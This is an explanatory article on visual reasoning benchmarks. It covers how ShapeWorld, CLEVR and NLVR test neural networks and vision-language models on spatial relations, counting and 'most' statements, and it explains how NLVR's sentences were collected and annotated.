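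The researchers generated 500,000 training items for each of ShapeWorld's three wordings: explicit ("A square is above a circle"), comparative ("The lower cross is green") and superlative ("The leftmost circle is gray"). They kept the other parts of the networks as similar as they could, trained each network for 200,000 rounds, and ran every experiment three times.

FiLM and RelNet reached about 97% on both comparatives and superlatives, and needed only 60,000 to 80,000 rounds. MC scored about 78% on comparatives and 85% on superlatives. SAN was only slightly better than the baseline on superlatives.

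An intermediate score such as MC's may not reflect much spatial ability. If the picture has no gray circle, a network can reject "The leftmost circle is gray" without comparing positions. Scores near 97% are harder to explain this way, because the network must also reject the statement when a gray circle is present but isn't the leftmost.

Explicit statements were much harder. FiLM scored 77% and RelNet 74%, and no other design beat the baseline by more than five points. Distance relations such as "closer to the triangle than" were harder than the four directions. The biggest difference came from how the caption described its objects. For the same relation, FiLM's accuracy was about 95% on statements like "A red shape is above a blue shape" and only about 66% on statements like "A square is above a circle."

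So most of the trouble with the second kind of statement probably came from having to find two shapes at once, rather than from the spatial relation. Kuhnle also tested captions that mention two objects without relating them, such as "A square exists besides a green shape." FiLM judged these correctly 100% of the time when both descriptions gave only a colour, but 75% of the time when both gave only a shape. The comparison is rough because the networks came from different training sets, but it suggests that having to find two shapes lowered FiLM's accuracy by 25 points, and adding "above" lowered it by about nine more.

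FiLM could recognise shapes, scoring 95% on existence statements that named only a shape, so the difficulty arose when one sentence contained two shapes. Comparatives and superlatives avoid this, at least when they concern direction, because they describe just one set of objects. Kuhnle and Copestake left the cause for later research.

### Two ways to supply position

FiLM and RelNet, unlike the other designs, received coordinate maps, two extra grids in which each cell contains its own horizontal or vertical position on a scale from −1 to 1. A layer that processes each cell separately applies the same calculation everywhere, so without these maps it has no direct information about where a cell is.

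Coordinates make superlatives easy in principle. To check whether the leftmost cross is red, a network could compute one map whose value at every cross is larger the further left the cross is, and a second map that does this for red crosses only. The highest value in the first map comes from the leftmost cross, so if the second map has the same highest value, that cross is red. FiLM ends by taking the highest value in each map, so it could use this method, although the experiments didn't examine whether it did.

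Kuhnle and Copestake tested how much coordinates matter by adding them to some networks and removing them from others. MC with coordinates did about as well as RelNet, and RelNet without them dropped to about the level of the original MC. With coordinates, SAN nearly caught up on superlatives and reached 91% on comparatives, but it didn't improve on explicit statements. Even the baseline gained almost 10 points on superlatives.

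RelNet's distinguishing feature is that it compares every pair of cells, which its designers intended to help with relations. Contrary to the usual account, these comparisons didn't seem to help with spatial statements, since MC doesn't make them and still matched RelNet with and without coordinates. They may help with other relations. Kuhnle found that RelNet scored 91% on statements about whether two objects had the same colour or shape, while MC, SAN and FiLM scored between 72% and 76%.

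FiLM was the exception, because removing its coordinates made almost no difference. Its convolutions also gave it spatial information. These are small filters that combine a cell with its eight neighbours, and they can treat the left neighbour differently from the right one. After four such layers, a cell can draw on information from up to four cells away in every direction, so a cell near the middle of the 8 by 8 grid could draw on all of it.

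Adding convolutions to MC didn't improve it when it still combined the sentence and image in its usual way. It improved when the researchers also adopted FiLM's method of rescaling the feature maps, and it then scored about four points higher on explicit statements than it had with coordinates.

It also matters when the network combines the image and the sentence. The baseline uses late fusion, summarising the image before the sentence has any influence. The summary is the same whether the sentence is about crosses or circles, so it may leave out the positions needed to judge the sentence. With early fusion, the sentence affects the processing while the features are still laid out as a grid. When Kuhnle and Copestake gave the baseline early fusion along with FiLM's rescaling and convolutions, it scored about 70% on explicit statements, 93% on comparatives and 94% on superlatives, almost as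 high as FiLM itself.

Early fusion with convolutions worked better than coordinate maps, but coordinate maps are easier to add to an existing design. Early fusion with convolutions doesn't fit RelNet, for example, because RelNet splits the grid into pairs of cells, which leaves no neighbours for a convolution to combine.

### Chance in 2018, 97% in 2019

FiLM's two scores on superlatives are hard to reconcile. The experiments differed in several ways at once.

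| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| FiLM on superlatives | 51% | about 97% |
| Properties compared | position, distance, size, shade | position, distance |
| Objects per training scene | up to 14 | 4 to 10 |
| Overlap | none | allowed |
| Image network | six layers | three layers |
| Grid it produces | 16 by 16 | 8 by 8 |
| Size of sentence network | 4,096 units | 512 units |
| Rounds of training | 100,000 | 200,000, but nearly solved by 80,000 |

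Size and shade may have made the earlier set harder, since a network had to learn several kinds of comparison. However, limiting the relational set to spatial relations did not help in 2018, which is evidence against this explanation. It doesn't rule the explanation out, because nobody reported the same check for superlatives.

The number of objects could also matter. More objects mean more candidates for "the leftmost circle" and make shapes harder to tell apart in a 64-pixel image. But FiLM handled number statements well in the crowded scenes of 2018.

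The image network is a plausible cause because of the grid size. Four layers of convolutions can connect cells up to four steps apart, which is enough for an 8-by-8 grid but covers only about half the width of a 16-by-16 one. On the larger grid, the network would have had to rely more on its coordinate maps to compare distant objects.

Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) reported an experiment in *Systematic Generalization* that makes the grid look less important. They trained networks from scratch on questions such as whether a letter A is left of a letter B, in 64-pixel images with five letters or digits. Their FiLM network also worked on a 16-by-16 grid, and all of its training questions were spatial. When training covered every pair of characters, it got fewer than 1% of the questions wrong. So FiLM could learn a spatial relation on a grid of that size without easier questions to start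 from.

That task was easier in some respects, since each object was a single symbol instead of a combination of colour and shape, and the network trained on a million examples for 200,000 rounds. FiLM again generalised poorly. When each character had appeared with only one partner on the other side of the relation in training, it got about 35% of the questions about new pairs wrong. RelNet, which tied with FiLM on ShapeWorld's superlatives, didn't learn the task at all.

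In the 2018 study, the same FiLM design learned superlatives, including those about size and shade, when the training mixture included easier statements. The network could therefore represent the solution, so its failure elsewhere more likely came from the learning process than from a limit on what it could compute. This fits Kuhnle's suspicion that network settings and changes to ShapeWorld were partly responsible.

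FiLM did worse on quantifier statements in the later experiments, scoring about 84% compared with 98% in 2018. The later scenes allowed objects to overlap, which may account for some of the difference.

The two studies show that FiLM can learn spatial superlatives from scratch, but that it can also fail to learn a broader set of them. They don't show why the results differed, because neither study started from one experiment and changed one setting at a time until the result flipped. The 2019 tests of coordinates and convolutions are stronger evidence about cause because they changed individual parts and kept the rest fixed. They explain why some designs did better than others in 2019, but FiLM already had both coordinates and convolutions when it failed in 2018, so they don't explain that failure.

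### What a CLEVR score predicted

A near-perfect score on CLEVR was a poor guide to performance on ShapeWorld, even though both tests use simple objects and similar spatial language. FiLM reached 97.7% on CLEVR, but in 2018 the same design, with a different image network, learned nothing from relational ShapeWorld statements. The researchers trained new networks for each test rather than moving a CLEVR-trained network to ShapeWorld.

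For a closer comparison, Kuhnle ran SAN, RelNet, MC and FiLM on CLEVR with the matched settings of the 2019 experiments. All four scored between 83% and 88% when they started from image features from a network pretrained on photographs. When they learned from raw pixels instead, as they did on ShapeWorld, they scored between 68% and 84%. On ShapeWorld's superlatives, their scores ranged from slightly above the baseline to 97%. CLEVR could distinguish between the designs to some extent, but a single overall score did not show how they differed on particular kinds of statement.

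High CLEVR scores could overstate how well a model handles even CLEVR's own language. In *CLOSURE*, Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) took phrases that CLEVR uses, such as "the same size as the brown cube", and put them into types of question where CLEVR never uses them, with similar pictures. Models with reported CLEVR accuracies of 97–99%, including FiLM, often failed on the new questions.

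The implications for pretrained models are less clear. FiLM failed in 2018 because it had to learn from a narrow set of difficult captions, and no general-purpose model learns that way. Training on easier items first worked, which suggests that broad pretraining should help. But pretraining on the wrong material may not help, since accuracy on existence statements fell from 100% to between 65% and 70% when Kuhnle and colleagues replaced FiLM's image network with one pretrained on photographs.

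Two studies from 2026 examined CLIP-style models, which match images to captions. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) trained small models from scratch on "images" made of a single row of ten pixels containing one or two objects. The models learned "is on the left of" and could apply it to pairs of objects they had never seen together. Increasing the variety of objects helped much more than increasing the variety of arrangements, which fits the earlier finding that a network learns attributes separately only when training requires it. Position information was again essential. When the researchers removed its main contribution to the image encoder's attention (the mechanism that weights parts of the input), accuracy at telling left from right fell to about 50%.

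A large pretrained model may be harder to change. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) describes further training of a pretrained CLIP model on 256,000 examples of relations, including one version that used computer-generated scenes. The model's accuracy on left and right stayed at chance, between 48.5% and 51.5%. Yet a simple calculation of position from its features, with no trained parts, was right 70–76% of the time both before and after the extra training. The features contained some information about left and right, but the score used to match images with captions didn't reflect it. Reading out that information differently was therefore a more promising approach for this model than the remedy for FiLM's chance-level score of 50.6% in 2018, which was to train on easier examples first.

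## When a model judges statements about number, does it count?

FiLM's near-perfect scores on number and quantifier statements in 2018 don't show that it counted. The captions used numbers no higher than five, and "more than half" requires only a comparison of two amounts, which people can often make at a glance. In *The meaning of "most" for visual question answering models*, Kuhnle and Copestake (2018) investigated how FiLM makes such comparisons. They used a method from psychology, designing scenes in which different strategies would lead to different mistakes.

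### Two ways to check "most"

Take the statement "Most of the shapes are red." Let R be the set of red shapes and N the set of all the others. In terms of totals, the statement is true if

|R| > |N|,

where |R| is the number of shapes in R. This is the same as saying that more than half the shapes are red. Another definition doesn't mention totals at all. It makes the statement true if one can pair every shape in N with a different shape in R and still have a red shape left over.

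The two definitions always give the same result. With five red shapes and three blue ones, there are more red shapes than blue, and pairing them leaves two red shapes over, so the statement is true under both definitions. With four of each, neither total is larger and pairing leaves nothing over, so the statement is false under both.

The two procedures fail on different pictures, though. A viewer who estimates the two totals will have trouble when they are close, wherever the shapes are. A viewer who pairs shapes off should find it easy when each red shape is next to a blue one, and hard when all the red shapes are on one side of the picture. Kuhnle and Copestake expected close totals to matter little for pairing, but this is true only if the pairing is careful, because missing a single shape can change the answer when the totals differ by one.

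In the original experiment, reported in *The Meaning of 'Most'*, Pietroski, Lidz and colleagues showed adults yellow and blue dots for 200 milliseconds and asked whether most of the dots were yellow. The results suggested that people weren't pairing yellow dots with blue ones. According to Kuhnle and Copestake, people compared estimated totals even where another method would have worked better. They may not always do this, since Register, Mollica and Piantadosi argue in *Semantic verification is flexible and sensitive to context* that people check such statements differently in different situations.

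### The ShapeWorld experiment

Kuhnle and Copestake trained two FiLM networks from scratch, each on about 100,000 images with five captions per image. The first network's captions used many numbers and quantifiers, such as "exactly two" and "more than a third", and only about 8% of the captions concerned halves. The second network's captions all used "more than half" or "less than half", which ShapeWorld generates in place of "most". The networks scored 98.9% and 99.4%, respectively, on new items of the same kinds they were trained on.

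The test scenes were less varied but more demanding. Each had just two kinds of object, differing only in colour or only in shape, in a ratio between 1:2 and 7:8. The caption said that more, or less, than half the shapes were of one kind. There were three layouts:

- In random scenes, the objects could be anywhere.
- In paired scenes, the program placed objects of the two kinds next to each other.
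- In partitioned scenes, the two kinds were on opposite sides of a dividing line.

The more numerous kind of object normally covers more of the picture, so a network could compare areas instead of numbers. To check, the researchers reran every test with object sizes adjusted so that both kinds covered the same area on average. They generated 1,024 items for each of the 48 conditions. The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent.

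| Training captions | Layout | 1:2 | 4:5 | 7:8 | 7:8, equal areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many quantifiers | random | 100 | 94 | 85 | 82 |
| Many quantifiers | paired | 99 | 93 | 82 | 80 |
| Many quantifiers | partitioned | 100 | 90 | 72 | 72 |
| Halves only | random | 100 | 93 | 87 | 82 |
| Halves only | paired | 100 | 90 | 79 | 76 |
| Halves only | partitioned | 100 | 86 | 80 | 80 |

Both networks were almost perfect at 1:2 in every layout and got worse as the totals came closer together. The effect of layout was smaller and less regular. Partitioning lowered the first network's score by 13 points at 7:8. That would make sense if the network paired objects off, but then the paired layout should have been the easiest. Instead, both networks did better on random scenes, perhaps because those most resembled their training data.

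### Weber's law

People and many animals have a rough sense of quantity, which psychologists call the approximate number system. It follows Weber's law, so how well someone can tell two quantities apart depends on their ratio, not their difference. Telling 7 from 8 is as hard as telling 14 from 16, and much harder than telling 1 from 2.

A common model assumes that estimates of n objects scatter around n with a standard deviation of w × n. The probability of correctly picking the larger of two sets, with m and n objects, is then

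Φ((n − m) / (w√(m² + n²))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The constant w is the Weber fraction, and a smaller w means more precise estimates. *Impact of High Mathematics Education on the Number Sense* puts the average for educated adults between 0.11 and 0.15.

Researchers also express the Weber fraction as the ratio at which a person answers correctly 75% of the time, halfway between chance and perfect accuracy. For w = 0.14, the formula gives 75% accuracy for comparing 7 with 8, a ratio of 1.14. Kuhnle and Copestake used this ratio for a typical adult.

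To find the same point for the network trained on many quantifiers, they added harder scenes with ratios of 8:9, 9:10 and 10:11. These scenes contained 17 to 21 objects, more than the network had seen in training. Its accuracy reached 75% at a ratio of about 1.11 in the random and paired layouts and 1.16 in the partitioned one. With w = 0.11, the formula predicts about 92% at 4:5 and 80% at 7:8, not far from the 94% and 85% measured on random scenes.

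The similarity to people is less impressive than it looks, because a network could be close to one human average but far from another. Guillaume and Van Rinsveld (2018), in *Comparing Numerical Comparison Tasks*, reviewed 68 studies and found that young adults' Weber fractions ranged from under 10% to over 60%.

### What else could cause a smooth decline

A network that counted perfectly would do as well at a ratio of 7:8 as at 1:2, so the decline rules out perfect counting. Kuhnle and Copestake thought FiLM couldn't count exactly in any case, because it runs through a fixed sequence of steps however many objects there are.

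Estimation fits the results better than error-prone counting does. Such counting could also lower accuracy at closer ratios, since missing one object matters more at 7:8 than at 5:10. But independent mistakes partly cancel out, so the error would grow with the square root of the number of objects, not in proportion to it. A network that counted this way and scored 75% at 9:10 would score only about 84% at 4:5, ten points below the actual network's score on random scenes.

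The test of Weber's law could have been stronger, because scenes had more objects as the ratios became closer, and either change might have caused the errors. Scenes were limited to 15 objects, so a 4:5 ratio had to be four objects against five, and 7:8 had to be seven against eight. Comparing results for four against five with results for eight against ten would have tested the law more directly.

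Training data may also have contributed. Near-ties are uncommon in random ShapeWorld scenes with many colours and shapes, so the networks had little practice with them. Kuhnle and Copestake replied that this should have caused a more sudden drop, and a larger one for the network that saw few captions about halves. Both networks declined gradually, and the one with fewer such captions did about as well except on partitioned scenes. Their second point isn't very strong, because captions about thirds, quarters and exact numbers could also have taught the network to compare amounts. Training the networks on many near-ties would be a better check.

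Covered area seems to have been a minor cue. A network that relied on it alone would have dropped to about 50% accuracy once the areas were equal, but at a ratio of 7:8 accuracy fell by between 0 and 5 points. Kuhnle and Copestake concluded that the network mainly used something like an approximate number system, with area and layout as secondary influences. Kuhnle later softened this conclusion when discussing the effect of ratio, saying only that the networks had learned something more sophisticated than superficial pattern matching.

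### How far current models can count

Current vision-language models can write out intermediate steps, so they aren't limited to a fixed sequence of operations as FiLM is. Most recent studies test whether these models can say how many objects are in a picture, which is harder than saying which of two groups is larger.

In early 2024, even the best models were unreliable at counting objects. Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2024), in *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI*, showed four models simple pictures of 1 to 10 objects. GPT-4V was right 73.9% of the time and Gemini 70.6%, while two older models scored below 30%.

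Models now differ widely in how many objects they can count accurately. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on black dots against a white background and calculated each one's counting range, the largest number of dots up to which it gave the exact total at least 80% of the time. When the models had to reply with only a number, the range was 3 for Grok 4.20, between 6 and 7 for five other models, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5, and 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges are approximate, with a 95% interval of 100 to 200 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Above their ranges, the models mostly gave totals that were too low.

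A high score may not require counting if the answers are far enough apart. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 10,800 images of up to 100 objects, and the best, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 84%. But the models chose from 12 options, and the larger options were far apart (18, 29, 46, 74 and 100), so a decent estimate was enough to pick the right one.

The same study included a check on area like the one in 2018. When Fu and colleagues kept the total area constant instead of letting it grow with the number of objects, accuracy rose from 78% to 79% for the four stronger models and from 20% to 32% for the three weaker ones. The models evidently didn't need area as a cue, although this condition also made the objects in small groups larger and so perhaps easier to see.

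### Estimating or enumerating

Testolin and colleagues tested directly for Weber's law by checking whether the spread of a model's answers grew in proportion to their average. GPT-4V's answers followed the law for people, butterflies and cards of regularly arranged clip art, but not for dots. Gemini's answers showed no regular pattern for most kinds of object. A model can therefore make errors without having a human-like number sense.

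In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied the errors Qwen3-VL-32B made in counting up to 20 black stones on small Go boards, with some white stones as distractors. Although the model wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy fell sharply beyond five stones and was close to chance beyond eight. Its answers were widely scattered, as estimates would be. When it counted characters in a text, by contrast, it was often wrong by exactly one, which looks more like a small fault in a counting procedure.

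The researchers also trained a simple classifier to detect from the model's internal features whether each board position held a black stone. Adding up the detections gave the total number of black stones with an average error below 0.1. Pang and colleagues called this the "hidden number", but their own code did the adding. The result shows that the model represented the individual stones, but not that it counted them.

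Their small network, trained from scratch, is a closer match for FiLM. It learned to count up to 49 stones in images and up to 99 characters in text. At 50 stones, its accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, and it often answered 49, 5 or 6. It could still judge whether an image of 50 to 99 stones and a list of characters had the same number of items, with over 70% accuracy. FiLM likewise continued to compare amounts in scenes with more objects than it had trained on, and it never had to output a total.

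Estimation can't explain the best results of 2026. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.11 would guess the exact number of dots in a group of 150 only about 2% of the time, while Gemini 3.7 Flash was right roughly 80% of the time. It probably counted the dots in hidden reasoning, which is text it generates before its answer and users don't see. Even when Jia and colleagues asked for only a number, the model typically used 480 tokens (short pieces of text) of hidden reasoning, rising to 3,146 for 150 dots.

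When the same model wrote out its steps in its reply, its range fell to 80. In 30 such replies about 80 or more dots, it counted row by row in six and was exactly right each time. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions, estimated the number in each and added the estimates, and was right only eight times.

### Do steps and tools help?

Jia and colleagues also gave the models a tool that draws a numbered tag at any point they select, much as a child counts by pointing at each object in turn. The table shows exact accuracy, in percent, for six of the nine models on 50 images of up to 60 dots.

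| Model | Number only | Step by step | With tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52 | 22 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36 | 58 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48 | 40 | 18 |
| Grok 4.5 | 54 | 66 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72 | 80 | 62 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 98 | 94 |

With only 50 images, some of these differences could be due to chance. But Flash-Lite's gains are statistically clear, and so are both of Qwen's losses and the losses with tags for GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.5. Tags tended to hurt models that couldn't place them accurately. GPT-5 mini's tags typically missed the centre of a dot by 4% of the image's width, compared with 0.16% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

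To test whether the tags determined the answer, the researchers secretly deleted one tag after the model's first round of tagging. Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced it in 84% of cases, and its final answer matched the number of visible tags, also in 84% of cases. This is good evidence that the model counts objects one by one, at least when it uses tags. GPT-5 mini replaced the missing tag only 33% of the time. Flash-Lite's counting was less reliable than you would expect from its improved score. When it tagged the same picture in opposite directions, its totals agreed only 44% of the time, compared with 65% when it repeated the same direction.

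Overlapping shapes remain a problem for models, as they were for FiLM. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) tested people and models on pictures of one to eight irregular shapes. Models trained to reason step by step scored 99.7% when the shapes were separate and each had its own colour. OpenAI's o3, which could crop and rotate the image, scored 100% on separate shapes of any colour. Neither approach significantly improved accuracy when neighbouring shapes overlapped by 60–80%, although people still did well. Naming each shape by its colour doesn't help a model that can't tell where one shape ends and the next begins.

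### "Most" in current models

A pretrained model may also misjudge "most" because it misinterprets the word. In *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025) asked 240 people and five models to estimate the proportion of squares in pictures of 100 black squares and white circles, and to complete a sentence about the squares with "a few", "some", "many" or "most". The two models trained for step-by-step reasoning estimated proportions better than the other three. GPT-4o sometimes chose "most" even when it had estimated that fewer than half the shapes were squares, so poor estimation can't be the only cause of its errors.

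People's use of "most" peaked when they estimated the proportion at above 90%, while the reasoning models favoured it between 51% and 70%. People were choosing the best description, so they might still accept "most" as true at 60%. But in *Are most and more than half truth-conditionally equivalent?*, Denić and Szymanik cite evidence that people sometimes take "most" to mean significantly more than half. ShapeWorld's "more than half" avoids this ambiguity, and FiLM had no earlier training on either phrase.

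The 2018 finding shows that a network can score 99% on number statements without counting exactly, but it doesn't describe current models in general, since the strongest can count well over a hundred dots. None of these later studies varied ratio and layout separately, as Kuhnle and Copestake did, so they don't show whether a current model counts or estimates when it only has to judge "more than half".

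## How was NLVR collected, and what reasoning do its sentences need?

Suhr and colleagues paid people to write NLVR's sentences, whereas ShapeWorld's captions are limited to what somebody has programmed. People describing a few coloured shapes may well write only "There is a blue triangle", so the researchers designed the images and the writing task to make such simple sentences useless.

### Three boxes of shapes

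An NLVR image has three grey boxes side by side, each holding one to eight objects. Each object is a small, medium or large triangle, square or circle in black, blue or yellow. Objects can't overlap or stick out of their box. Half the generated images are "scatter" images, where the objects can be anywhere in a box. The other half are "tower" images, where each box has a stack of up to four squares of the same size.

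This allows only 27 kinds of object. More colours and shapes would have made the images more varied, but Suhr and colleagues expected writers would then just point out differences in colour or shape. With so few properties, writers had to combine them, and the sentences became more complex.

The three boxes let writers describe groups of objects. Besides counting the yellow squares, as they could in a single open picture, writers can count the boxes that contain a yellow square, compare two boxes, or say something about every box. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that translates NLVR sentences into small programs. The system mistranslated "there are 2 boxes with a triangle closely touching a corner" by counting triangles instead of boxes. If both triangles are in the same box, the system's version is true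 and the original sentence is false.

### Writing a sentence

Each writing task used four images, which the researchers produced and presented as follows:

1. A program generated images A and B independently, either both scatter or both tower.
2. It made image C by shuffling A's objects among the three boxes, and image D by doing the same with B's objects. Shuffled squares from a tower image had to form towers again.
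3. A worker looked at all four images and wrote one sentence that was true of A and B but false of C and D.
4. The sentence could not mention the images by name or refer to the order of the boxes, as in "In the rightmost square..."

The shuffling is what rules out simple sentences. Suppose A and C contain these six objects:

| Image | First box | Second box | Third box |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | black circle, blue triangle, yellow square | yellow circle, yellow square | black triangle |
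| C | black circle, black triangle | yellow square, yellow square, blue triangle | yellow circle |

"There is a blue triangle" and "There are exactly three yellow objects" are true of both A and C, because the shuffling only moved the objects. A sentence about the image's overall contents therefore can't distinguish A from C. The worker has to describe something that the shuffling changed, such as which objects share a box or where they are within it.

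In *Natural Language for Visual Reasoning*, a set of slides about the corpus, Suhr, Lewis and colleagues gave the example "There is a box with 3 items of all 3 different colors." This sentence would work here because it is true of A, whose first box has three items of three different colours, and false of C, where the only box with three items has just two colours.

The sentence also has to be true of B, which usually has different objects in different places, so a worker can't just describe something peculiar to A and has to find a pattern that both share. In *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs*, which presents the later version with photographs, Suhr, Zhou and colleagues pointed out that researchers can't control real images in this way.

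### Checking the labels

Suhr and colleagues hired ten people through Upwork, a website for freelancers. They completed 3,974 writing tasks, each pairing one sentence with four images, for a total of 15,896 sentence-image pairs. The writing task implied an answer for each pair, but the researchers had the pairs judged separately in a second phase. Annotators saw each sentence with one image at a time and judged it true, false or nonsensical, ignoring bad grammar. The boxes were in a random order, so a sentence that broke the rule about box order could get a different answer from the one its writer intended.

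The new label differed from the implied one for 8.2% of the pairs. The writing task should have made half the labels true, but about 56% are true in the finished corpus, so most of the changes must have been from false to true. Writers seem to have often missed something in C or D that made their sentence true. That's an easy mistake with a sentence beginning "There is a box", because it is false only if none of the three boxes fits the description.

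The researchers collected one judgement for each training pair and five for each of the others. They dropped a pair if the most common judgement was "nonsensical", or if the leading answer was less than two votes ahead, as in a three-to-two split. This removed 522 pairs and left 15,374. Disputed pairs are probably more common in the training data, where a single judgement can't reveal disagreement.

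To measure agreement on the development and test data, Suhr and colleagues used two statistics that correct for chance. One of them, Fleiss' kappa, is

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C),

where P is the share of pairs of judgements that agree and C is the share that would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.709 before pruning and 0.808 afterwards. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, rose from 0.768 to 0.831. When 56% of answers are "true", C is about 0.51, so a kappa of 0.808 means that two annotators gave the same answer roughly 90% of the time. Some of the improvement was inevitable, since pruning removes the pairs that people disagree about most.

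In their later work on photographs, Suhr and colleagues estimated human accuracy on NLVR at about 95%. Kuhnle and Copestake expected people to be more accurate on ShapeWorld, which leaves out doubtful cases.

### From 15,374 pairs to 92,244 examples

Because the sentences don't refer to the order of the boxes, rearranging the boxes doesn't change the answer. Three boxes have six possible orders, so the researchers turned each of the 15,374 judged pairs into six examples, for a total of 92,244. They collected the data for each split separately.

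| Split | Sentences | Judged pairs | Examples | Judgements per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3,163 | 12,410 | 74,460 | 1 |
| Development | 267 | 990 | 5,940 | 5 |
| Public test | 266 | 989 | 5,934 | 5 |
| Unreleased test | 266 | 985 | 5,910 | 5 |
| Total | 3,962 | 15,374 | 92,244 | |

The test sets contain far fewer sentences than examples. The 5,934 public test examples use only 266 sentences, most of which appear in 24 examples each (four images, each in six orders). A system that misunderstands one sentence can therefore get many examples wrong at once.

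Suhr and colleagues kept the second test set private, so other researchers had to submit a trained model to get a score on it. This made it harder to tune a system to the test. Wu, Brantley and colleagues (2022) reported in *lilGym* that the set had since become public. They merged the two test sets and turned NLVR into an environment in which an agent adds and removes shapes until a sentence becomes true or false.

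Wu and colleagues also found fewer different sentences than the official total of 3,962 "unique" sentences. After merging duplicates, they kept 2,661. The official total apparently counts the same wording again whenever it came from a different writing task. Some statements were used many times, with up to 43 images for a single statement, which would take at least 11 writing tasks to produce.

### What the sentences contain

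Suhr and colleagues analysed 200 of the 267 development sentences by hand to find out what they require, and did the same for 200 questions about photographs from the VQA dataset. The table shows the percentage with each feature. Some NLVR examples are only part of a sentence.

| Feature | NLVR | VQA | Example from NLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 88 | 11.5 | "There is a tower with yellow base" |
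| Exact number | 66 | 11.5 | "There are exactly four objects not touching any edge" |
| Spatial relation | 66 | 42.5 | "a yellow block above a yellow block" |
| Presupposition | 19.5 | 80 | "the three black items are the same in shape" |
| Coordination | 17 | 5 | "There are 2 blue circles and 1 blue triangle" |
| Range of numbers | 16 | 1 | "at least one square and at least three triangles" |
| Negation | 9.5 | 1 | "at least two yellow squares not touching any edge" |
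| Universal statement | 7.5 | 1 | "There is a black item in every box" |
| Reference back to something | 3 | 6.5 | "a blue triangle touching the wall with its side" |
| Comparison | 3 | 1 | "only one item has a different color" |

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. For example, "the three black items are the same in shape" is neither true nor false if no box has three black items. Presupposition is the main feature that is much more common in VQA than in NLVR. VQA questions such as "What is the dog carrying?" presuppose that there is a dog and that it is carrying something.

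The NLVR percentages add up to 295.5, so an average sentence has about three of these features. The rarer features are hard to study separately because a system's accuracy on each depends on so few sentences. In the sample, only 15 sentences made universal statements, 19 had a negation and 6 had a comparison.

In the same analysis, 23% of NLVR sentences were ambiguous because a phrase beginning with a preposition could attach to more than one word. For example, in "a black block on a black block as the base of a tower", the base could be the lower block or both blocks together. Another 4.5% were ambiguous because "and" could join either two short phrases or two longer ones.

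NLVR has no category for superlatives, but "base" and "top" work much like ShapeWorld's "lowermost" and "uppermost". Each box has its own base and top, so a reader has to look for the lowest object in every box, rather than once in the whole image as in ShapeWorld.

Suhr and colleagues described the language as diverse, which the table supports when NLVR is compared with VQA. But the sentences are also repetitive. They average 11.2 words and use a vocabulary of only 262. Wu and colleagues noted that some writers relied on stock openings such as "there is". Goldman and colleagues replaced words for things such as colours, shapes and numbers with general labels, so that "exactly 3 yellow squares" and "at least 2 blue circles" had the same pattern. About 200 patterns then covered roughly half the training sentences. NLVR had only ten annotators, so it partly reflects their habits.

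### Two sentences in logical form

The structured representation of an NLVR image consists of three lists of objects, one for each box. Suhr and colleagues printed the representation of a tower image in their supplementary material. Each block is 20 pixels wide and high, and y is the distance from the top of the box to the top of the block.

| Block | y | First box | Second box | Third box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
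| Top | 38 | blue | yellow | yellow |
| Middle | 59 | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| Base | 80 | black | blue | blue |

The sentence that goes with this image claims that exactly one tower has a blue block at the base and a yellow block at the top. Let base(b) be the block in box b with the largest y, and top(b) the one with the smallest. The sentence is true if

|{b : base(b) is blue and top(b) is yellow}| = 1.

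The first box doesn't qualify because its base is black. The second and third do, so two boxes qualify and the sentence is false, which matches its label in the corpus.

To judge this sentence, a model has to find two blocks in each box, check their colours, and count the boxes that pass both checks. Both checks must apply to the same box. Otherwise, the model could wrongly count a blue base in one tower and a yellow top in another as one matching tower.

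Another sentence from the corpus is "there is one tower with a yellow block above a yellow block." One possible translation is

|{b : b contains yellow blocks u and v with y(u) < y(v)}| ≥ 1.

The first box has only one yellow block. In the second and third, the yellow blocks are at 38 and 59, so both boxes qualify and the sentence is true of this image. But this depends on reading "one" as "at least one". If the writer meant "exactly one", the sign should be = instead of ≥, and the sentence is false.

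People use number words to mean either "exactly" or "at least", and the writing task gave no rule for choosing between them. Goldman and colleagues translated "One tower has a yellow base" with an equality in one place and an inequality in another. They also counted it as an error when their system interpreted "there are 2" as "exactly 2" instead of "at least 2". ShapeWorld avoids this ambiguity because its captions always specify which meaning applies.

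### "Touching", "nearly touching" and "base"

Logic also needs exact definitions of words that people apply by eye, such as "touching". In the tower image, the top of each base block is at 80 and the bottom of the block above it is at 59 + 20 = 79, which leaves a one-pixel gap. Most people would say that the blocks touch, but a program that requires contact would find no touching blocks in the image. The program needs a threshold instead, such as treating any gap of up to two pixels as touching.

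The threshold matters because NLVR sentences often mention objects that touch each other, a corner, or the "wall", "edge" or "side" of a box. In Wu and colleagues' environment, an object snaps into contact with another when the agent places it close enough, because sentences about touching would otherwise be hard to satisfy.

One sentence in NLVR is "There is a box with 2 triangles of same color nearly touching each other." A programmer has to choose the largest gap that counts as "nearly" and decide whether triangles that actually touch count. The sentence and the instructions to writers don't specify either.

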